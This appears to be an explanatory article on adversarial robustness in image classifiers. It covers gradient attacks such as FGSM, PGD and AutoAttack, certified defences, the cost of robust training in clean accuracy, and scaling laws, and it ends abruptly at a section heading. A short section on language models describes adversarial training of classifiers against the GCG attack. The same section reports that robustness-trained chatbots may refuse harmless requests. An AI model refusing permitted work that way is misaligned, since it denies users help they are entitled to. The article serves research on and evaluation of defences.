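# Adversarial robustness: its cost in accuracy, intrinsically robust models and certified defences

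## Adversarial examples, and how robustness is defined and measured

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the usual illustration, an attacker takes a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The classifier then assigns the altered photograph to another class, often with high confidence. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to classify inputs correctly despite such changes.

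The problem is older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) cite work from 2004 that found adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks for images, and coined the term "adversarial examples", in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). This was puzzling because the networks did well on new images. They tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every image, much as there is a rational number close to every point on the number line.

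Models trained to resist such changes tend to lose accuracy on ordinary inputs, and much of the research is about why. Researchers also study whether a model's design alone could make it resistant, and how far they can prove a model's resistance mathematically. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. An attacker can change pixel values by any small amount, which makes both the attacks and the mathematics simpler than for text.

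### Threat models and two kinds of accuracy

A threat model is the set of changes that researchers assume an attacker can make, and it defines what counts as a "small" change. Most research also assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model, on the view that a defence should hold in the worst case.

To a classifier, an image is a list x of numbers between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a much-used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so every image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The attacker adds a second list, δ, of the same length. Two norms, or measures of size, are standard:

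‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

An ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in an image at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the full range. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can change a single value by 0.5 or all 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image by about 0.009 each.

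Write f(x) for the class that the model assigns and y for the correct label. Then, for an example (x, y) drawn at random,

clean accuracy = P[ f(x) = y ]

robust accuracy at ε = P[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because δ = 0 is always a permitted change. The definition only makes sense if the correct label stays the same throughout the permitted set, so ε has to be small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, so no classifier could be robust to such an attack.

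Robustness in this sense is a modest demand. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) call resistance to small ℓp changes (the family of norms that includes ℓ∞ and ℓ2) necessary but not sufficient. Real attackers need not limit themselves to such changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, where researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images and had not computed any optimal δ.

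### A linear example

One does not need a deep network to produce an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a linear classifier with enough inputs is already vulnerable. Take a classifier that computes one score,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let it have 3,072 inputs and let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who wants to lower the score subtracts ε from each input with a positive weight and adds ε to each input with a negative weight. Every one of these changes pushes the score the same way, so the total movement is

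ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96.

An image with a score of 0.9 therefore changes from "cat" to "dog", though no colour value has moved by more than about 3%.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each input moves by +ε or −ε with equal probability, the effects mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the change in the score is only ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The score of 0.9 is more than fifty standard deviations from the point where the answer changes. A classifier can therefore be highly reliable under ordinary noise and still fail against a deliberate change. The gap widens with dimension because, for a given average weight, the attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs n, while the effect of noise grows only with √n.

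Goodfellow and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks with the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss (a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability) with respect to each input value, then changes every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, an early type of neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those answers. Training the network on digits with random noise added made little difference, and the error rates for two kinds of noise were 86.2% and 90.4%.

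It is less clear whether linearity causes adversarial examples in deep networks. The argument assumes that the network behaves linearly between an image and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found the two images in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. The arithmetic above is exact for linear models, but for deep networks it is better taken as a way to construct effective attacks than as a settled explanation.

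### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

If ordinary training leaves a model open to worst-case changes, an obvious remedy is to train on the worst case. Mądry and colleagues wrote this down as a min–max problem. With θ for the model's parameters and L for its loss, the aim is to find

the θ that minimises the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

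In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the most damaging permitted change to a given example. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses parameters for which even that change does little harm. Adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch of examples, an attack searches for the worst altered versions, and the training step then updates the parameters using those versions and their correct labels.

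Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size. PGD starts from a random point within the permitted set around x. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss, moves every input value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into the permitted set. For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection moves any value more than ε from its original back to the limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255.

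They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images but with very similar losses, which they took as evidence that gradient-based methods would rarely find anything much worse. This is an empirical finding and could fail to hold for another network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that because the inner maximum is only approximate, training minimises a quantity below the true worst-case loss and does not guarantee robustness.

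### Why attacks give an upper estimate

An adversarial example for an image proves that the model is not robust at that image, but a failed attack does not prove that it is, because the attack may have been too weak. The share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a fixed set of attacks, called the empirical robust accuracy, is therefore an upper estimate of robust accuracy. Many papers call it just "robust accuracy", a usage that *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces to Mądry and colleagues.

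Their CIFAR-10 results show how much measured robustness depends on the attack. The same network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. Accuracy fell from one attack to the next because each was better at finding perturbations that cause errors.

Worse errors come from gradient masking, where a network appears robust only because attacks fail to find adversarial examples that exist. This can happen when the network gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions, and so without changing its true robustness.

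Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set out to make such mistakes harder. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual loss;
- the same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
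- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. On 49 published models without random components, it gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. For a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Another model's accuracy was 89.48% under the first attack in the list and 0.00% under the second.

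RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack under common rules. Its standard limits on perturbation size are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Croce and colleagues excluded models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at prediction time, because these features often obstruct attacks without making the model more robust. They also added a warning for cases where Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, succeeds noticeably more often than the gradient-based attacks, because this probably means the gradients are misleading. In the case that prompted the warning, AutoAttack had put robust accuracy at 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack thirty times lowered it to 7.40%.

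AutoAttack remains the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes, but its results are still upper estimates of robust accuracy. On RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with a hundred classes, one entry's accuracy drops from 44.78% under AutoAttack to 42.25% under an attack adapted to that defence. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that RobustBench's newest entry dates from 2024. It also compared 186 of the benchmark's models with ordinary ones and found none that matched the best ordinary model's clean accuracy.

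### Certificates and lower bounds

A certificate approaches the true value from the other side. It is a computed proof that no change below a stated size, the certified radius, alters the model's answer at a given input. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a certificate of radius at least ε. Both conditions matter, because a certificate shows only that an answer is stable, and a wrong answer can be perfectly stable. An input without a certificate may still be robust, so certified accuracy is a lower bound:

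certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The lower bound from verification and the upper bound from attacks are sometimes close. Croce and Hein report an MNIST network with a verified lower bound of 93.32% at ε = 0.3 and an AutoAttack result of 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.64 percentage points. The gap is often wide, especially for networks that were not trained with certification in mind. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which makes it impractical for large ones.

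The simplest certificates rest on two quantities. The margin is the difference between the classifier's highest class score and its second highest. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input: if the input moves by a distance r, the output moves by at most L × r. Suppose the margin is m and distances are ℓ2. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower the top score by m/2 and raise its rival by m/2, which moves the list of scores by m/√2. The input must then have moved by at least

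m / (√2 × L),

and this is a certified radius. With L = 1, a margin of 1 gives a radius of about 0.71, enough to certify the answer at ε = 0.5, while a margin of 0.6 gives only 0.42. If the available value of L is a loose overestimate, the radius comes out too small, however robust the network is. Methods that propagate bounds through a network, build in a small L or average predictions over random noise are different ways of getting useful radii.

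Brau and colleagues describe being robust and being provably robust as logically independent. The CIFAR-10 network above resisted AutoAttack on 44% of test images, but its training supplied no proof of robustness for any of them. The linear classifier is fragile, yet anyone can compute a perfect certificate for it by hand, because an image's ℓ∞ distance from the decision boundary is exactly |s(x)| divided by the sum of the weights' magnitudes, here 30.72. For an image with a score of 0.1, the certified radius is about 0.0033, which is less than one brightness step.

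Vassilev and colleagues name three challenges for the field. First, systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to have poor robustness, and systems optimised for robustness may lose accuracy, so organisations may have to decide which they value more. Second, few algorithms have security proofs, and some theoretical results imply that fully robust systems may be impossible without further assumptions. Third, evaluation is still unreliable, because researchers use different assumptions and methods and because a defence must also withstand attacks that nobody has devised yet. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves and to report its accuracy and robustness together, since a method that improves one and worsens the other is not clearly an improvement.

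## How much accuracy robust training costs

Researchers call the loss of clean accuracy in robust models the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but the phrase covers three claims that need different evidence:

- The robust models that people have trained so far are less accurate on unaltered inputs than ordinary models.
- No known method can raise one kind of accuracy without lowering the other.
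- No classifier could have both kinds of accuracy, however people trained it.

Tests of existing models can show whether there is a gap. The claim about known methods concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other known model is at least as good on both clean and robust accuracy and better on one. On CIFAR-10, a network with 93% clean and 71% robust accuracy is better on both measures than one with 87% and 44%, so the second is not on the frontier. A network with 95% and 70% would join the first on the frontier, since each is better on one measure. The frontier changes when somebody trains a better model. The claim that no classifier could be both accurate and robust is about the data, and it needs a mathematical argument, because test results cover only the models people have built.

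### The gap to ordinary models

Papers on robust training usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy of an ordinary model on the same images. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% cannot tell whether robust training lowered accuracy by two points or ten. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for the 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards. It subtracts an ordinary model's clean accuracy from each robust model's, and repeats this with several ordinary models. Some come from Papers with Code, a public collection of benchmark results: the best model, the median model, and the best up to the year the robust model appeared. Another has the same architecture as the robust model, meaning the same type and arrangement of layers. The table gives averages over all the robust models on each leaderboard.

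| Leaderboard | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Best ordinary model | Points below the best | Points below the median | Points below a matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 99.50% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 99.50% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 96.08% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 |
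| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 91.00% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 |

The average gap is therefore 7.7 to 29.5 points compared with the best ordinary model, and 3.5 to 17.5 points compared with an ordinary model of matched architecture. Using the best ordinary model from the same year barely changes the first range, because ordinary models had already reached 99.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2019.

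Even for a single robust model, the measured loss of accuracy depends heavily on which ordinary model it is compared with. In 2023 Zekai Wang and colleagues trained a robust WideResNet-28-10, an image network with wide layers (the two numbers give its depth and width). RobustBench lists its clean accuracy as 92.44%. That is 7.06 points below the best ordinary model, 3.56 points below the 96.00% that *VanillaBench* uses for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, and 2.34 points below the 94.78% that RobustBench lists for one. Someone choosing a classifier for a product, who is free to use any architecture, gives up about seven points by choosing the robust model. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of adversarial training should compare it with an ordinary network of the same architecture, though the difference still varies by more than a point depending on who trained that network.

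Percentage points also understate the loss when accuracy is close to 100%. The robust network misclassifies 7.56% of unaltered images, which is nearly twice the error rate of the ordinary network with 96.00% accuracy and fifteen times that of the best ordinary model.

The matched comparison is imperfect. For 94 of the 184 models with a match, *VanillaBench* found no published score for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture, so it used a related one. With exact matches only, the average gap ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points, though the CIFAR-100 figure is then based on ten models. Many robust models were also trained on millions of additional images that the ordinary network never saw, so the gap probably understates the effect of robust training alone. Some of the best ordinary models also benefit from extra data, because they were pretrained on huge outside collections. *VanillaBench*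 tried to filter these out, but the top score on every leaderboard stayed the same. The top ImageNet score is from CoCa, which was pretrained on billions of images, so the filter evidently misses some of these models.

Averages over a whole leaderboard also include old and unusual models. One CIFAR-10 entry has a clean accuracy of 44.73% because its designers trained it for provable robustness, which tends to reduce accuracy more than other robust training does. Among the ten most robust models on each leaderboard, clean accuracy is on average 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, 5.7 under the ℓ2 limit, 13.1 for ImageNet and 21.2 for CIFAR-100.

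Robust models have lower clean accuracy than ordinary models on every leaderboard, but the gap has narrowed. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 60.25% for those of 2020 to 77.35% for those of 2024, while the best ordinary model improved only from 90.20% to 91.00%. Robust accuracy rose over the same years. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests RobustBench's ImageNet models on a common set of 1,000 images. Two of them, from 2022 and 2024, use the same architecture with the same 87.8 million parameters. Better training raised clean accuracy from 75.3% in the earlier model to 79.1% in the later one, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.8% to 53.1%.

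### A loss function with a dial

Within one method, designers often do face a choice between the two kinds of accuracy. The best-known method that makes the choice explicit is TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Write p(x) for the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the classes for an image x. TRADES minimises the average, over the training images, of

L(θ, x, y) + β × [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ].

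The term on the left is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability on the unaltered image. The bracket measures how far an attacker can move the model's probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of the difference between two lists of probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

It is zero when the lists are identical. The correct label does not appear in the bracket, so this part of the loss favours a model that gives the same answer before and after the attack, even if that answer is wrong. Only the ordinary loss trains the model to give the right answer.

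The weight β sets how strongly training penalises changes in a model's predictions under attack. Suppose two models each choose between two classes. Model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.4 after the attack, so the attack succeeds. Model B gives it 0.6 and 0.55, and classifies both images correctly. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 for A and −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.511 for B, and the KL terms are about 0.551 and 0.005. Training favours A when β = 0.5, because the total losses are 0.38 for A and 0.51 for B. When β = 5, the totals are 2.86 and 0.54, so it favours B.

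In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) give a formula that connects TRADES to other kinds of training. The formula is the clean loss plus β times the attacked loss minus the clean loss, that is, clean + β(attacked − clean). Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, β = ½ weights clean and attacked images equally, and β = 1 cancels the clean loss, which leaves the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Replacing the difference with the KL term gives TRADES.

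On RobustBench, the original TRADES network has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture, has 87.14% and 44.04%. TRADES gained much less robustness for a similar loss of clean accuracy when Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 with each method. It lowered clean accuracy from 87.49% to 85.35% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.96% to 51.88%. Most of the original difference in robustness therefore probably came from other details of training.

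Turning up β does not always buy robustness either. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied it for a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

| | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
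| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

As β rose from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell by more than two points and robust accuracy fell slightly. Zekai Wang and colleagues had found that robust accuracy was highest at β = 5 for WideResNets. The best setting evidently depends on the network, and a badly chosen one can lower clean accuracy without improving robustness.

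### More training images

Additional training images improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy much more than new loss functions did, since robust training needs more data than ordinary training. Yair Carmon and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary classifier to label unlabelled photographs, then treated those labels as correct during robust training. Their WideResNet-28-10 has 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench, well above the original TRADES network on both measures.

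Sven Gowal and colleagues (2021) did without outside photographs. They trained a generative model on the CIFAR-10 training images and had it produce 100 million new ones. Zekai Wang and colleagues repeated the idea in 2023 with a better diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image step by step. RobustBench has results for the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, at each stage:

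| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| with 100 million generated images (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| with 50 million images from a better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

These networks also differ in other details of training, but Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of generated images. They trained one vision transformer repeatedly and changed only the share of generated images in each batch. With no generated images, it classified 77.16% of clean test images correctly and 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% generated images, both figures rose by about 17 points, to 94.40% and 73.77%.

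Gains like these suggest that robustness can improve without lowering clean accuracy. The robust models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary models, which might also improve if they trained on the same generated images.

### Combining an accurate and a robust classifier

A designer can also keep two networks, one accurate and one robust, and average their answers. Let a and r be the lists of class probabilities from the accurate and the robust network, and let α be the weight on the robust one. The mixture is

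(1 − α) × a + α × r.

Suppose that, under every permitted change to an image, the robust network gives the correct class a probability higher than any other by at least m. The worst that the accurate network can do is to put all its probability on one wrong class. The mixture still answers correctly if α × m > 1 − α, that is, if

m > (1 − α) / α.

With α = 0.6, the robust network needs a lead of more than 0.67. If an attacked picture of a cat makes the accurate network give "dog" a probability of 1, but the robust network gives "cat" 0.88 and "dog" 0.06, the mixture correctly favours "cat", by 0.53 to 0.44. On an unaltered picture of a cat, the robust network might wrongly favour "dog", by 0.45 to 0.40. If the accurate network gives "cat" 0.98 and "dog" 0.01, the mixture is still correct, with 0.63 for "cat" and 0.27 for "dog". The mixture works when the robust network has high confidence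 in its correct answers and low confidence in its wrong ones.

MixedNUTS, which Yatong Bai and colleagues published in 2024, strengthens that pattern by passing the robust network's scores through a simple nonlinear function before mixing. Neither network needs further training. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists MixedNUTS at 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, against 93.25% and 70.69% for the large network of Zekai Wang and colleagues. The trade-off is much better on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, where MixedNUTS gains nearly eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy (83.08% and 41.80%, against 75.22% and 42.66%). Its robust figures come from a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture. The drawback is that both networks have to process every image.

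*Generalist++* avoids that overhead by averaging the networks' parameters. One copy of a network trains on clean images and another on attacked images. A third copy keeps a running average of their parameters, and the first two periodically restart from that average to keep them from drifting too far apart. Only the averaged network is needed after training.

### Scaling laws for robust training

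More images and larger networks both help, but computing power alone may not close the remaining gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that models' failure rate under milder disturbances, averaged over random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, fell by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. However, none of those disturbances is chosen to be a model's worst case, and the ordinary WideResNet on RobustBench scores 0.0% under AutoAttack.

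The main evidence on worst-case changes comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. To do this, they trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 images from seven generators. The training sets held between 5 million and 100 million images, and the networks generally saw each image once. All the runs used TRADES with β = 5 and a limit of 8/255. The researchers measured the generators' quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero when the two distributions match. The scores ranged from 35.54 for the worst generator to 1.65 for the best.

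With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, their main formula has the form

loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E.

The A term is the loss that comes from the network being too small, and it shrinks as N grows. The B term shrinks as the number of images grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. B and E both depend on the quality of the images, so a poor generator leads to a higher minimum loss, however many images it produces. The researchers fitted A, B, E and the exponents to 40 runs on images from the best generator, then used three other generators to fit the effect of quality. The formula accurately predicted the losses on two generators that they had not used for fitting.

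The formula also gives the best way to divide computing power between network size and number of images. With good images, the best network size grows roughly as computing power to the power 0.48, and the best number of images as computing power to the power 0.52. With ten times the computing power, the network should therefore be about three times as large and trained on about 3.3 times as many images. By this standard, the previous record holder, the WideResNet-70-16 of Zekai Wang and colleagues, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the older network.

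Their largest network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Its training data held seven generated images for every real one. A network trained only on generated images did almost as well, reaching 71.7% under AutoAttack and 93.27% on clean images.

Extrapolated, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited data and computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues also put human performance at about 90%, and matching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their own record, and would take 25,000 high-end graphics processors of 2024 about 3,000 years.

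These numbers come from experiments with WideResNets, TRADES and one dataset of small images, and the estimate of 10³⁰ is an extrapolation many orders of magnitude beyond any run in the fit. A different architecture or training method would have its own curve. Bartoldson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and call for more efficient algorithms and better architectures rather than more compute. The result is good evidence that the methods of 2024 could not close the gap by scale, but it doesn't rule out that other methods will.

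### Images that no longer fit their labels

A floor in a fitted formula might mean that the formula is wrong or that part of the test is impossible. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and then classified the originals. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

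Accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

Some attacked images no longer showed what their labels said. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants named the labelled class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a clear picture of something else, and most participants made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Bartoldson and colleagues often describe about 10% of the attacked data as invalid, but that figure is the average human error rate.

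If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like a dog, the picture is a poor test of robustness, because a classifier that answers "dog" is arguably right. On such small pictures, a limit of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change the correct label. Removing the 727 images made invalid in this way raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network is still 17 points behind people, so invalid images explain only part of its shortfall.

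The study is small, and its three human participants knew the purpose of the research. Treating 90% as a limit on human performance is also a problem, because AutoAttack searched for changes that would fool the network, and people might score lower on changes designed to fool them. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so attacks may produce more invalid images as networks improve, and the limit could move. The match between the predicted plateau and the human score is suggestive, but the two numbers come from very different calculations and might agree partly by chance.

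### Results since 2024

RobustBench, whose newest entries date from 2024, still ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ changes. MeanSparse, a modified version of that network, appeared to beat it with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* counts MeanSparse as the most robust model. An attack that accounted for the modification lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

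Wu and colleagues passed the record with a model that is not on the leaderboard. They trained a large vision transformer for 10,000 epochs (passes through a training set) with generated images, and it reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. Those scores are 1.3 and 2.1 points higher than the previous record holder's. Going by RobustBench's best known figures, the transformer beats every robust model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard on both measures, including the mixtures that traded some robustness for accuracy. Training a smaller transformer for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 94.92% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.52%.

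On CIFAR-100 the large transformer reached 82.45% on clean images and 44.07% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is higher than the 80.75% that *VanillaBench* gives for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but 13.6 points below that of the best ordinary model. The same network can therefore appear to have lost no accuracy or a great deal, depending on which ordinary model it is compared with.

Changes to the training procedure alone have brought smaller gains. *Robust Alignment* focuses on training images near the decision boundary, defined as those whose predicted class changes under an attack a tenth of the usual size. Weakening the attacks on these images during training improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robustness. The full method adds a term that makes the network respond more evenly to blends of attacked images. With a small network on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92%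 to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%, compared with standard adversarial training. On a WideResNet-28-10, the gain in clean accuracy was 0.05 points, well within the variation between runs.

Another way to preserve accuracy is to fine-tune a pretrained network while limiting the loss of what it has already learned. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adjusted only about 5% of a pretrained network's parameters, those with the largest gradients during attacks. On a vision transformer, this gave 3.04 points more clean accuracy and 2.83 points more accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack than LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters. It also gave higher robust accuracy than adversarial training of the whole network.

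Other new methods still lower accuracy when they increase robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99 points for a small CIFAR-10 network against the worst of several attacks, with a decrease in clean accuracy that it calls modest. The best known trade-off between accuracy and robustness has improved several times, so far mostly through more data, longer training and different architectures.

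### The cost in language models

A language model has no single counterpart to clean accuracy, because people use it for many tasks. Training a chatbot to resist manipulative prompts may also make it refuse harmless requests that resemble them. A test that counts only successful attacks would not detect this problem, and would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, warns that adversarial training can harm performance on unattacked data.

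Robust training also takes computing power. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured this for classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. The researchers trained each classifier in repeated rounds against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose which pieces of a text to replace. They recorded the computing power needed to push the attack's success rate below 10%. For classifiers of film reviews, the computing power needed grew as model size to the power 0.35, so a model ten times as large needed about 2.2 times as much. The interval for the exponent is wide, from 0.15 to 0.54. For spam filters the exponent was higher, between 0.55 and 0.66 depending on which model size the researchers left out.

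In both tasks, the computing power needed for the defence grew more slowly than model size. Training against a strong attack was essential. When the researchers used a weaker attack that replaced text at random, no spam classifier of any size reached the target. These experiments measured the computing power needed for robustness in narrow classification tasks, not how often a robust chatbot refuses harmless requests.

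## The argument that the conflict lies in the data

Better training has narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models, but it may be unable to close it. If the conflict lies in the data, no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust, however people train it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many weak patterns, each barely related to the correct label, together predict it better than the few strong patterns do.
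2. An attacker can reverse all the weak patterns with a small change to the input.
3. Real data, such as photographs, have both of these properties.
4. The most accurate classifiers must therefore rely on weak patterns and be fragile, while a robust classifier has to ignore them and lose accuracy.

Data with the first two properties is easy to invent, and the conclusion has been proved for such data. Whether it also holds for real data is disputed.

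### Data with an unavoidable trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed the standard example. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

strong feature = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

each weak feature = η × y + noise

The noise is independent for each feature and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

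Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The strong feature gives the correct label 95% of the time. A single weak feature is almost useless, because its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of 0.03 × y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time.

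Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06 × y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03 × y to −0.03 × y, so the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite label. The strong feature's magnitude shrinks from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so its sign stays the same.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
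| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

### A bound for every classifier

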